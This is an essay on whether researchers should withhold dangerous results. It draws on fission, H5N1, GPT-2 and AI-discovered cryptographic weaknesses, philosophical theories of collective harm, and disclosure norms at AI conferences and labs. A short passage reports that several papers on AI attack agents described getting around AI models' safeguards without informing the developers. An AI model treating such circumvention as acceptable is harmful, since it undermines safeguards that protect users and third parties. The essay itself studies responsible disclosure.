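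Both expect other researchers to rediscover the results, but they disagree about whether the delay is long enough to be useful. Estimates of the delay vary. One of Reuters' sources said that some people put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Nic Carter, who expects Chinese open models to make the same discoveries after six to nine months. Mowshowitz himself guesses about twelve months.

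The interval has to be compared with the time defenders need. American and British authorities had set a goal of upgrading by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and to finish their critical systems earlier. Google and the software community Mozilla have also sped up their plans, Geo News reports.

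Suppose rivals find the weaknesses at a constant rate. The table gives the chance that an organisation finishes upgrading before they do.

| Average time until rivals find the weaknesses | Upgrade takes six months | Upgrade takes until the start of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 37% | 0.03% |
| One year | 61% | 2% |
| Two years | 78% | 13% |

An organisation that keeps to the old timetable will almost certainly be too late, even if secrecy lasts two years on average. One that upgrades in six months has a good chance of being in time, and each extra month of secrecy is valuable to it. Sullivan's argument is therefore strong for defenders who upgrade quickly, but secrecy helps the rest very little, and they are probably the majority, since few organisations have the staff of Anthropic or Google.

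Publishing the method might persuade some of the slow organisations to hurry, because a vague warning is easy to ignore and outside experts can't check how serious the problem is. Before the announcement, Schneier (2026) pointed out in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a result can amaze cryptographers without breaking any real traffic. Organisations that don't know which kind of result this is may reasonably spend their money elsewhere. But researchers can supply this information without publishing the method, for example by naming the affected algorithms or letting an independent panel such as the Cryptography Incident Review Group examine the work in confidence.

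The data that adversaries have already collected is a further reason for secrecy. US officials fear that China could eventually read encrypted data it has stolen over about fifteen years. Upgrading encryption protects only future messages, so the stolen data stays safe only if the attack remains unknown until the secrets no longer matter. Schneier's argument is weakest in this case, and Sullivan's is stronger than the table implies.

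It is too early to say how this case will end. If the companies had published the method in October, well-funded attackers could have begun work immediately, while most defenders would have needed months or years. If the companies had told no one, most organisations would probably have kept to the old timetable. The private reports and the public warning seem to have led organisations to upgrade faster, and neither required publishing the method.

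The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He is probably right in the long run, but a temporary monopoly can be enough for a defender who needs only six months.

### Holders, rediscovery and defences

The fission case contains two different results, so the table lists them separately.

| Result | Who else had it | How easily others could find it | Defence available | Probable effect of withholding |
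|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission, 1939 | At least three other groups within months | Easily, once fission was public | None | Almost none |
| Graphite measurements, 1940 | Nobody known | Less easily, as Bothe's error shows | None | Possibly none, but with a small chance of a very large effect |
| H5N1 details, 2011 | Two groups, plus reviewers and editors | With specialist skills and laboratories | Partial | About half a year's delay |
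| Full GPT-2 model, 2019 | Nobody at first, then two replicators | With about $50,000 of computing | Weak | Six months' delay before the first public copy |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | Two companies and at least one government | In about a month for a leading laboratory, unknown for others | Strong for future data, none for stolen data | Too early to say |

The number of groups that had the results mattered most in 1939. Szilard needed every group to agree to stay silent, and he wasn't in touch with the one in Leningrad. When the Paris group refused, he and Fermi had little reason to stay silent, so they published too. In 2026, the two companies known to have the results were already talking to the same government and could agree on a joint statement.

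But a count of who has a result goes out of date quickly if the result is easy to find. Only OpenAI had GPT-2 in February 2019, and by the end of August anyone could download a version of similar size. The graphite result stayed secret longer because it required an accurate measurement on unusually pure material, and a competent rival got it wrong. Researchers, who know how easily they could repeat their own experiment, tend to overlook how hard it is for a rival who doesn't know which details matter.

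Delaying publication is more useful when people can put a defence in place before the results come out. Health agencies could finish little during the half-year delay over H5N1, whereas six months is enough for a well-organised company to replace its cryptography. There was no defence to install against a fission bomb, so the only protection against a German one was for Germany not to build it, or for its enemies to build one first.

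These four cases cannot show how often withholding works, because they are too few and too different to average. They are included because they are famous and well documented, and they leave out withheld results that nobody ever rediscovered and many that turned out to be harmless. Even for these four, the column on effects relies on guesses about what people would have done with the withheld information.

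### From cryptography to AI capabilities

GPT-2 was the only one of the four that was a result about AI. AI found the cryptographic weaknesses, but they are results about something else. Someone who knows the mathematics may need a lot of computing power to use it, but doesn't have to use AI. Three differences affect how much an AI researcher can learn from the case.

The first is that a replacement already existed. Cryptographers had spent years preparing the post-quantum standards because they feared quantum computers, so the companies could tell everyone what to do without explaining why in detail. Few dangerous AI capabilities have a ready-made defense like this. In 2019, for example, people had no tested standard they could adopt to protect themselves from fake news.

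Proposed attacks in cryptography are also easier to check than many AI methods, because an attack either recovers a key or doesn't. Other researchers may therefore rediscover them faster, though the researcher's network attack is almost as easy to check.

The third difference is that the models that found the weaknesses could presumably find them again for someone else, even though Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods. Withholding the methods would have achieved much less if customers could have used the models to find the same weaknesses. The companies therefore also tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

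This part applies directly to AI research. If the researcher found her method with a rented AI model, she can ask the company that runs it to block similar requests, though she would have to tell the company enough about the method to recognise them. She can't do anything similar for models that people have already downloaded.

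## Reasons to withhold that do not depend on changing the outcome

Suppose the ten other groups will all present their methods at a conference next week. Attackers need only four papers, so the attacks will start that week and cost companies $110 million whatever the researcher does. Her paper wouldn't warn the vendors, who already know what is coming. Since withholding it would neither prevent nor delay the attacks, any reason she still has to withhold it can't depend on changing the outcome.

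Some examples suggest that a person can have reason not to contribute to a harm even when the contribution changes nothing. Vance, in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, discusses a case from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which four people are pushing a car off a cliff with someone trapped inside, although three would be enough. A passer-by joins in, which makes no difference to the outcome but is clearly wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong attributes this to the passer-by's intention to harm. Vance replies with a version in which everyone pushes only for the exercise, knowing that the person inside will die, and joining in still seems wrong. Like the people in Vance's version, the researcher foresees the harm, in this case the attacks, without intending it.

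### Wrong as one of a set

Neither of the two shooters makes the victim worse off than he would otherwise have been, but Parfit (1984) thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He argues in *Reasons and Persons* that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because "it is one of a set of acts that together harm ...".

This needs a rule for who belongs to the set. If the two shooters and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest set of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. That set includes both shooters and leaves out Astaire.

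For the eleven papers, there is no single smallest set of research groups whose silence would have prevented the attacks. Any eight groups would have been enough, and there are 165 ways of choosing eight from eleven. Parfit met the same difficulty with five people who stand on a platform to raise a lift when four would be enough. One solution is to blame everyone who belongs to at least one of the smallest sets. The researcher would then act wrongly by publishing, because she belongs to 120 of the 165.

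Even with this repair, the rule excuses someone who publishes only because enough others will. Suppose she would have stayed silent if seven of the other groups had. Those seven could then have prevented the attacks by themselves, since their silence would have led to hers and left only three papers. The smallest groups that could have prevented the attacks now have seven members, and she is in none of them. Parfit accepts a similar verdict about a man who has been tricked into drinking a fatal poison. Someone who knows this saves another person's life in a way that kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit concludes that only the poisoner harms him, because the rescuer would not have killed him if he had not been poisoned. On this reading, a researcher's willingness to publish whatever the others do is what counts against her.

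Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, doubts that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Each person can reply that her act isn't one of those that do the harm, because it makes no difference. Nefsky adds that Parfit later admitted his rules did not cover the acts he had meant to condemn.

Parfit then gave up the proposal. In an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he argues that the two shooters together act wrongly, given all the facts, although neither does individually. Whether each deserves blame depends on what he believed and intended. A shooter who doesn't know about the other is attempting murder. If the two agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because the outcome was not yet settled. Similarly, if the researcher helped persuade the other groups to present their methods,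 she may have acted wrongly in doing so, because her choice could still affect theirs.

If the researcher had no part in the others' decision to publish, Parfit's later view of her choice depends on whether that decision is final. If staying silent requires no sacrifice, she should do so when there is "the slightest chance" that enough others will too, because her silence can't make matters worse and might make them better. If there is no chance, we can judge only her motives.

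### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky has a different answer, which is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. In an online essay, *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she points out that people sometimes think of their vote as real progress towards electing a candidate, without imagining that it will decide the election. She thinks they are right. What matters is that the act isn't superfluous. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out her conditions, which for the researcher's silence come to this:

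- The attacks might not happen, at least partly because enough groups stayed silent.
- The attacks might happen, at least partly because too few groups stayed silent.

When all ten other groups are certain to publish, the first condition fails, so Nefsky's account gives the researcher no reason to withhold. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* retells Nefsky's example of a driver who adds money to a parking meter that someone has already paid until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. The police see time on the meter and don't give her a ticket. Her money is part of the reason, but it could not have helped, because the meter already had enough money in it. The researcher's silence is superfluous for the opposite reason, because nothing can now prevent the attacks.

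That changes once the others are likely, rather than certain, to publish. If each of the ten is 90 per cent likely to publish, and they decide independently, there is about a 1 in 110,000 chance that at least seven stay silent. Both conditions then hold, so she has a reason to help, but it is unclear how strong that reason is. According to Asker, Nefsky wants reasons that a minor gain in pleasure or convenience can't easily outweigh. It would be strange if a reason that strong appeared when the chance of avoiding the attacks rose from zero to 1 in 110,000. If its strength instead depends on the chance, it may add little to the expected difference, which here is about $960 of damage. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks sets stricter conditions for a duty to contribute, requiring that the prospect of success be good enough and that the person be able to raise its probability to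 an appropriate extent.

Nefsky's view differs most from a calculation of expected difference when the other groups all make the same choice. Suppose a funder's advice will lead either all ten groups or none of them to publish, so the researcher's paper can't be the fourth. Nefsky's conditions still hold, because the attacks might or might not happen depending on how many groups stay silent, but the researcher's own silence seems pointless.

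Fanciullo objects to Nefsky's account with a similar example. A single machine will release either 9,999 pints of water for Parfit's thirsty men or none, and someone is deciding whether to add another pint. Adding it seems useless whether or not the machine releases the water. Nefsky could reply that her conditions concern a shortage of acts, and a machine doesn't act. Fanciullo answers that, on that view, there would be no reason to help even if 9,999 separate machines each had the same chance of adding a pint as a person would, which is hard to believe. Nefsky's reply wouldn't work for the funder's advice anyway, because the ten groups are made up of people.

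In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) proposes that people have a reason to act when a good outcome is still possible and the act makes it more secure. Preventing the attacks would require eight groups to change their minds if the researcher publishes, but only seven if she withholds her work. Whether this gives her a reason to withhold depends on which outcomes count as possible. If she is right to rule out all seven groups changing their minds, she has no such reason.

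### Complicity

Complicity may be a reason to withhold research even when withholding it would not change the outcome. The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people act together when each intends to do her part in a shared project, and that everyone who takes part is an "inclusive author" of what they do together. Nefsky describes Kutz's example of two people having a picnic. While one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. The one who fetched the drinks has done nothing wrong but may still owe the gardener an apology or some help with the cost, because the picnic was hers too.

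The eleven groups are rivals with no shared project, and none of them is trying to bring about the attacks. Kutz recognises that many harms are "unstructured" in this way, including much environmental damage. His account would apply if the researcher had joined the others in building a common set of attack tools. Even then, it would show only that she was accountable for the result, not that she shouldn't have taken part. She might owe the companies help with repairs, for example, and she could give that help after publishing.

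Her silence might be her part in a shared effort to prevent the attacks. Nefsky thinks this leads to a dilemma. If doing her part means helping the effort succeed, silence that doesn't help doesn't count. If it only means expressing support, she could do that just as well in another way, such as by signing a public letter against the release of attack methods. She could sign the letter and still publish her paper, although the other signatories might object.

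The philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren drop the requirement of a shared intention. On their view, which Nefsky discusses, a person participates in a harm by adding to a quantity that does damage once there is enough of it. In Parfit's desert case that quantity is the water in the cart, and here it is the number of public attack methods, so a researcher would clearly participate by publishing another one. Nefsky objects that adding to the quantity seems to matter morally only because people assume that the addition could have an effect.

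Barry and Øverland propose that people have a reason not to risk their actions being part of the set of conditions that actually causes a harm. Their proposal applies most directly to the conference. All eleven papers will be public before the attacks begin, so if she publishes, hers will almost certainly be in that set.

Their proposal depends heavily on timing, however. *Individual contributions to collective harm* applies it to Kagan's butcher, who orders chickens in crates of 25. If 67 people each buy a chicken and know everyone's place in the queue, the first 50 have a reason not to buy, but the last 17 don't. The researcher could also escape the constraint by publishing after the damage was done, which hardly seems to answer the moral worry about arming attackers. Barry and Øverland also allow other considerations to outweigh the reason. For instance, Tom may shovel his waste into Robinson's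 lake if he has to in order to save his own life.

Vance sets similar limits. He argues that joining a harmful group activity is wrong if the harm is severe, the person intends or foresees it, and refraining doesn't require a great sacrifice. Sinnott-Armstrong objects with the example of someone in a noisy airport who says loudly, "I wish everyone would be quiet." The remark adds to noise that makes passengers miss their flights, but it doesn't seem immoral. Vance answers that it would be wrong if the stakes were high enough, for example if the speaker knew the noise would make a courier carrying a kidney for transplant miss her flight.

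By Vance's standard, wanting one more publication is probably a poor excuse for publishing dangerous research. Losing the credit hurts the researcher, but rarely very much. The decision is harder when the paper would protect other people, because withholding it would harm them.

Bernard Williams's idea of integrity adds a reason that doesn't depend on belonging to any group. He thought each person is specially responsible for what she does herself, and that morality shouldn't require her to set aside the commitments she has built her life around whenever a calculation goes against them. A researcher who went into security to keep criminals out of networks may feel unable to publish a method for breaking in. A colleague with different commitments need not share this reason. The researcher also has to be clear about what her commitment is, because if it is to protect networks, and her paper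 would help defenders, integrity may favour publishing.

### If everyone did the same

Another way to object to publishing is to ask, "What if everyone did that?" The attacks happen if all eleven groups publish but not if they all stay silent. By this test, the researcher should withhold even when she knows that nobody else will. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly advise choosing the decision one would want for the whole field, though they offer this as guidance on publication norms.

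Whether publishing passes the test depends on how the researcher describes it. "Publishing attack methods" fails, but "publishing when it makes no difference" may pass. Parfit notes in *Reasons and Persons* that he could rationally want nobody to contribute to a good cause when they know their contribution would be useless. By 1988 he was warning that ignoring what other people will in fact do can be disastrous.

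*What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (Pinkert 2015) gives an example of such a disaster. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river. Each employs 100 people, and another 100 live by fishing downstream. Waste from either factory alone would kill all the fish. If both owners produce cleanly, all 300 people keep their livelihoods. If both pollute, only the 200 factory workers do. If only one produces cleanly, that factory can't compete and closes, and the fish die anyway, so only the other factory's 100 workers keep their livelihoods.

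Both owners are going to pollute whatever the other does, and both know it. If Ann switched to clean production, she would put her workers out of a job without saving any fish. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same would lead her to switch anyway, which Pinkert calls reckless. But he also thinks something must be wrong with at least one of the owners, since together they could easily have done much better.

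Pinkert faults the two owners, Ann and Ben, for what they would do in other circumstances. Ann acts rightly by polluting, given that Ben will, but she would also pollute if he didn't. A good person acts well in the actual situation and is also ready to act well if others behave differently. If both owners had this readiness and knew it, both would produce cleanly.

The researcher can therefore publish at the conference without acting wrongly, but she ought to be someone who would have held back if enough others had. Parfit's rule has the same exception for a person who publishes only because enough others will, and Pinkert explains it in terms of character.

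Pinkert also suggests that people should let others know they are ready to cooperate. His example is a rich warlord who will buy the same number of weapons whichever dealers supply them. A dealer could sign a contract not to sell, on condition that enough others sign too. She could also stop selling to show the others that she is willing to cooperate. The researcher could make a similar offer that takes effect only if eight of the eleven groups accept it. Until then she would give up little, unless the offer revealed what she had found.

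Withholding a paper without telling anyone is a poor signal, because nobody notices a paper that doesn't appear. Similarly, Nefsky argues in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that turning off the lights at home is unlikely to influence a government and may at best affect a few friends. A researcher with ten rivals has a better chance of influencing them than one household has of influencing a country, but only if they know she is withholding her work. If her signal does persuade them to withhold theirs, then the attacks were not inevitable.

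In *The Difference We Make*, Forcehimes and Semrau (2015) reject Pinkert's proposal because it makes two demands that can conflict. They imagine a man who is about to kill twenty children but will spare nineteen if a visitor kills one. Killing the child has the best outcome, but it may numb the visitor so badly that he acts wrongly in many other situations. The researcher faces a milder version of this conflict. If she gets used to publishing attack methods because others will publish them anyway, she may find it harder to stop when withholding them would change the outcome.

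They also ask how Ann and Ben became so stubborn. If Ann made herself uncooperative when her choice could still have affected the outcome, that choice was wrong. She can't excuse it by pointing to Ben's stubbornness if his only excuse is her own stubbornness. The researcher should likewise ask why her ten rivals are certain to publish. It may be only because each expects the rest to, and a conversation might still change that.

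Pinkert acknowledges that people can be ready to respond to one another only if they can find out what the others are doing. If the eleven groups submit their papers in secret on the same day, none of them can wait to see whether the others hold back, so they would have to talk beforehand.

### The empty gesture

Suppose again that the researcher's paper would save some companies $1 million, and that the ten other groups are still certain to publish. If she withholds it, the companies lose that money, she loses the credit, and other researchers lose the chance to build on her work. In return, she can say that she wasn't one of the people who armed the attackers, but that doesn't help the companies.

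Parfit's example of trapped miners illustrates the objection. Four people can save a hundred miners by standing on a platform, and four are already on their way. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If he joins, he takes part in rescuing the hundred, but the ten die and no additional miners are saved. A researcher who gives up $1 million of other people's money to stay out of a harm she can't prevent seems to make a similar mistake, by caring more about which group she belongs to than about what happens.

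This weakens the comparison with the car on the cliff. The passer-by who helps to push does no good to anyone. If joining in were the only way to get a second passenger out of the car, most people would want him to join. The example therefore supports a reason not to take part when doing so is pointless, but not one strong enough to justify leaving someone else unprotected.

Permitting people to stop trying when trying can't work is not a defect in a moral theory either. A theory fails on its own terms if its followers together cause a harm they all wanted to avoid. To prevent the attacks, at least eight of the eleven groups had to stay silent. If only five would ever hold back for moral reasons, those five could not have prevented the attacks even together, and the fault lies with the other six. If eight or more would hold back, the researcher has little basis for being certain that everyone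 else will publish.

This argument is convincing when the others' decisions really are fixed, but weaker when everyone is wrongly certain of what the others will do. All eleven groups may be willing to hold back, yet each may have good evidence that the rest will publish. Pinkert calculates that Ann should pollute if she thinks the chance that Ben will produce cleanly is no more than one third. If Ben thinks the same about her, both will pollute, although each would have preferred to cooperate. The objection depends on the researcher knowing what others will do, and her colleague's remark that the method "will be circulating within the year" doesn't give her that knowledge.

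### When others are certain, likely or unlikely to publish

The table sorts the views by how likely at least four other groups are to publish. The last column covers the case where they probably won't, but might.

| View | Certain | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected difference | No reason to withhold | Depends on the chance that hers is the fourth paper | The same |
| Parfit in 1984 | Withhold, unless she would have held back with enough others | The same, if enough others do publish | No objection if the attacks never happen |
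| Parfit in 1988 | Only her motives matter | Withhold if silence is free, otherwise weigh the chances | The same |
| Nefsky's helping account | No reason | A reason of uncertain strength | The same |
| Kutz | No reason without a shared project | The same | The same |
| Barry and Øverland | A reason, which benefits can outweigh | A slightly weaker reason | A much weaker reason |
| "What if everyone did that?" | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
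| Pinkert | May publish, but should be ready to hold back with enough others | Weigh the chances and offer to hold back | The same |

The views disagree most when the others are certain to publish. If the researcher would gain only credit, Barry and Øverland's reason makes silence the better choice for anyone who accepts it. If her paper would protect people, the case for publishing is stronger, and only the "everyone" test clearly forbids it, but that test would also require Ann to close her factory even though closing it would achieve nothing.

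The answers are much the same if she is certain to be replaced, for example by a rival who would publish the fourth paper if, and only if, she didn't. Her silence is again superfluous on Nefsky's account, and her paper would again be in Barry and Øverland's set. Pinkert's arms dealers are also certain to be replaced, and he doesn't think they act wrongly by selling.

When the other groups are likely but not certain to publish, she should give more weight to what her silence might change, and making them a conditional offer is worth more than silence alone. When they are unlikely to publish, the answer depends mainly on how many papers the attacks require. If one is enough, publishing hers would probably cause the attacks, which is reason enough to withhold it without a theory of complicity.

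## Norms and rules on disclosing AI research

If all eleven groups already followed the same disclosure rules, the researcher could more easily offer to hold back on condition that the others do too. As of late 2026, no such rules cover AI research as a whole. An employer can forbid its staff to publish, a conference can reject a paper, and a government can restrict a few kinds of information. But if she works at a university and has made no promises to a funder, she can usually post her network attack online without asking anyone.

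### From advice to conference rules

In March 2019, a few weeks after holding back GPT-2, OpenAI hosted a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaigners. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish invented breakthroughs, such as a system that finds software flaws automatically. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes a discussion that began with the concern that other laboratories might publish anyway. On that view, a review could probably gain only months or years, and the panel should ask what defenders could do in that time. In a survey afterwards, some of the 20 researchers preferred openness in almost every case, some wanted review before publication, and others favoured sharing within trusted groups. They agreed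 that any restrictions should be standard across the field.

Two years later came the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), with six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report more in their papers, including their motivation, the possible consequences and the computing power they used.
2. They should make it normal to discuss the consequences of research.
3. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier in a project.
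4. Leaders should commend researchers who identify harmful consequences.
5. Conferences and journals should consider, in peer review, how well authors have dealt with consequences.
6. They should set up a separate review process for risky papers.

None of these calls for withholding a result. They were meant to build a habit of considering harm in a field with little practice at it. The Partnership itself warned that they might create a false sense of security.

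NeurIPS, one of the three main machine-learning conferences, required a statement of broader impact in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist in 2021. Under its 2025 rules, the organisers reject any paper that lacks the checklist. Authors have to say whether they discussed possible harms and whether they put safeguards on any model or dataset with a high risk of misuse, but answering "no" doesn't automatically lead to rejection. Reviewers can refer a worrying paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the organisers. ICML requires an impact statement, though authors who see nothing to highlight can use a standard sentence that says so. ICLR requires authors to accept a code of ethics, but the ethics statement is optional. At all three, the researcher would have to write something about misuse, or at least tick a box, but she could still present her whole method.

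Security conferences are a more natural place for her paper, and their 2026 rules are stricter. *Recognition Without Mitigation* compares six of them with 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Most of those papers predate the rules.

| What authors should do | Conferences that always require it | Conferences that require or encourage it in some cases | Papers that did it |
|---|---|---|---|
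| Include a titled ethics section | 2 | 2 | 37% |
| Weigh benefits against harms | 3 | 2 | 7%, though 44% mentioned both |
| Describe mitigations | 1 | 3 | 15% had a concrete one against misuse |
| Discuss misuse | 0 | 2 | 57% |
| Report new flaws to vendors | 0 | 4 | The only paper that found any |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. USENIX Security has the strictest rules, which require authors to either describe mitigations or list the risks they have left unmitigated. The researcher could comply by admitting that criminals will be able to use her method and that she knows no defence. Reviewers might still reject the paper, but she may have already posted it as a preprint, and rejection wouldn't remove the copies people had downloaded.

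### The employer's permission

Company researchers usually need their employer's approval to publish, and companies rarely explain how they decide. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review. Researchers had to convince several staff members before publishing, and papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" faced a six-month embargo. Former researchers said the company had become reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs.

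Six months is longer than the 3.4-month delay that the researcher's silence would produce under the earlier assumptions. But an embargo on commercially valuable papers does not serve safety well, because it delays a harmless way to train models more cheaply but not a dangerous attack that has no commercial value.

Other laboratories seem to decide case by case. Anthropic researchers have said they are generally free to publish, provided a paper is judged worth the effort and the risk. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it had become much harder to publish about a problem without also offering a solution. That would be a sensible rule for the network attack, where a few months' silence might give vendors time to write a patch. But when nobody inside the company can solve a problem, the rule prevents outsiders who might solve it from learning about it.

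The Partnership on AI sees several benefits for companies that review their own research, including fewer legal problems and more public trust. It also warns that researchers may avoid a slow process, and suggests approving low-risk work quickly so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Small organisations may be unable to afford a review.

### What the law restricts

US export law mostly doesn't restrict published research. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, don't apply to most information that is freely available to the public, and a paper counts as freely available once it is posted online. The regulations also exempt research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, if the researchers haven't accepted restrictions on publishing for commercial or national security reasons.

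These exemptions can make it legally riskier to share a result with a few people than to publish it. The regulations cover technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's protections, which could include the researcher's method. If she publishes the method, it falls outside the regulations. If she reports a flaw to a foreign vendor, an exemption for vulnerability disclosure applies. But she may need a licence or another exception to send the unpublished method to a trusted colleague abroad for a second opinion. Export rules were also one reason the plan to redact the H5N1 papers was dropped in 2012.

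In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful AI models, but exempted weights that a developer had published. The department abandoned the rule that May.

European export rules have a similar exemption for basic scientific research, but officials can read it narrowly. Dutch officials decided that Ron Fouchier's work on bird flu had a practical aim, so he needed a licence before he could publish.

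Governments can forbid publication in only a few areas. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as someone produces it, even if they never worked for the government. In 1979 a judge used the act to block *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb for several months, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material. No such law covers AI or cryptography. In 1981 a committee convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Some did, but the agency could only ask them to make changes.

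The law can also help someone who wants to raise an alarm without publishing. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

### Ways to share part of a result

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a problem tells those who can fix it before telling the public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company used AI to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June 2026, asked academics to check the work, and gave advance copies to the US government and to industry. It then announced the attack on the standards agency's public mailing list when it released the results. Disclosure was easy in this case because HAWK had known designers and was still only a proposal.

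Many AI capabilities have no equivalent of HAWK's designers. The Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, where the weakness is in human eyesight. A researcher could tell people who work on detection, but anyone can claim to do that, and asking around may reveal the danger. The researcher with the network attack knows which vendors to tell about particular flaws, but she may not know whom to tell about a method that will keep finding new ones.

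#### Tiered access to data and code

A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found a way to share a dangerous result with selected people and still publish a paper. Companies that make DNA to order screen the ordered sequences to avoid supplying genes for toxins. In *Science* in October 2025, the team reported that freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. The team produced more than 70,000 designs based on 72 proteins, working only on computers. It then helped the software's makers update their screening tools, which afterwards caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

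The paper explains the problem and the fix but leaves out the sensitive data and code. A non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, stores this material in tiers by how dangerous it is. Scientists who want access say who they are and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved scientists sign an agreement not to pass the material on. The arrangement also includes a procedure for releasing material that is no longer dangerous.

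This arrangement lets other scientists check the work, which full secrecy would prevent. It needs an organisation that will still be answering requests in ten years, and Microsoft gave money for that purpose. The team could also reach the makers of screening software before publishing, because there are few of them. The researcher could copy the arrangement for her code if a computer security body agreed to run it. No one has set up such a body for AI attack methods in general.

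#### A ladder of disclosure

Navaie proposes a general scheme of four disclosure levels for AI safety research. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the network attack.

| Level | What the researcher releases | For the network attack |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data and results | The whole method, with working code |
| Public with redactions | Everything except the dangerous parts | The success rate, without the code or prompts |
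| Controlled access | Sensitive material to vetted people | The method, to vendors and chosen testers |
| Delayed release | A notice now and the material later | A notice now, and the method once vendors have a defence |

A committee would choose the disclosure level. It would include the researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. They would write down who could misuse the result and how, how much harm that might do, whether redaction would help, which level applies, and when to reconsider. Any omission would count against the restriction. The members would sign an entry in a public log, and anyone who objected could have a new committee review the decision.

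The public entry makes it harder for researchers to withhold embarrassing results by claiming they are dangerous. For the network attack, an entry may be too risky, because news that a method exists could remove most of the delay gained by keeping it secret. The committee could keep the entry private until the review date, but outsiders would have nothing to challenge until then.

#### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

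In November 2026, 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). They offer advice on "how to disclose a break", telling those affected, and planning for the next one. Steve Weis of Anthropic announced the group but said it was independent of the company.

Anthropic sent its findings on lattice cryptography, a leading family of post-quantum methods, to several members of CIRG on 16 November. Two weeks later, Anthropic published the findings, and CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. According to the assessment, the new attack matters in theory but would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations on a quantum computer to break even the smallest versions of the current US standards. CIRG advised organisations to keep adopting those standards, at the highest security level they can manage.

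A reader who saw only the headline "AI finds attack on post-quantum cryptography" might have done the opposite. The panel had seen the work early, so it could correct that impression on the first day. Showing a panel the work early would also suit a result that the finder never publishes.

Schneier expected the cryptographers' review group to examine any code-breaking results that AI systems discover. But Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that the group hadn't stated on its website how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. Laboratories seem free not to consult it.

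### What researchers do in practice

Of the 54 papers on attack agents, 27 came without source code or prompts. Only four of these included a security reason for the decision or an offer of restricted access. The other 23 had no statement on code availability. Some researchers may have withheld code out of caution, but others may have been protecting a product or may never have tidied up the code, so one half overstates the share who withheld anything because of the danger.

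Papers that withheld material mentioned misuse less often than papers that released code or prompts (44 per cent against 70 per cent). They also offered countermeasures less often (26 per cent against 41 per cent of the others), where a countermeasure could be as general as advice to keep systems up to date. This may be because people who release an attack tool feel more need to justify themselves.

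Most of the precautions in these papers protected the experiment. Of the papers, 91 per cent described measures such as running the agent in an isolated network or having a person approve its commands. Nine papers described getting around an AI model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. Only two pointed out a serious danger of their own method, that better models would make the tool more useful to attackers.

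The audit covers only what the papers say, so it would miss a team that quietly warned a vendor. The differences between groups of 27 papers could also partly be chance. Still, more than half the papers acknowledged the danger, and fewer than one in six described any specific action to address it. If the ten other groups behave like these researchers, the colleague is right to expect several of them to publish.

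### What a shared norm adds

A norm can change how other researchers behave, which one person's restraint does not. Suppose the attacks need four papers and each of the ten other groups is 80 per cent likely to publish. If the researcher stays silent, the attacks are still 99.9 per cent likely, and she prevents only about $87,000 of expected damage. If a norm lowers each group's chance of publishing to 30 per cent, the attacks become 35 per cent likely when she stays silent. The norm prevents about $71 million of expected damage, roughly 800 times as much as her silence does without it. It also raises the value of her own restraint to $29 million, because her paper is much more likely to be the fourth one needed.

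A norm can reduce what researchers lose by withholding their work. The Partnership on AI describes a researcher who misses out on credit for a discovery because there is no way to register it without publishing. She could partly solve this by publishing a hash of her paper, a short string of characters that a program computes from the text. Nobody can work out the paper from the hash, but once she releases the paper, anyone can check that the two match. This proves that she had the result when she published the hash. Hiring committees would still have to give her credit for a paper they couldn't read for two years, and they will do that only if it becomes customary.

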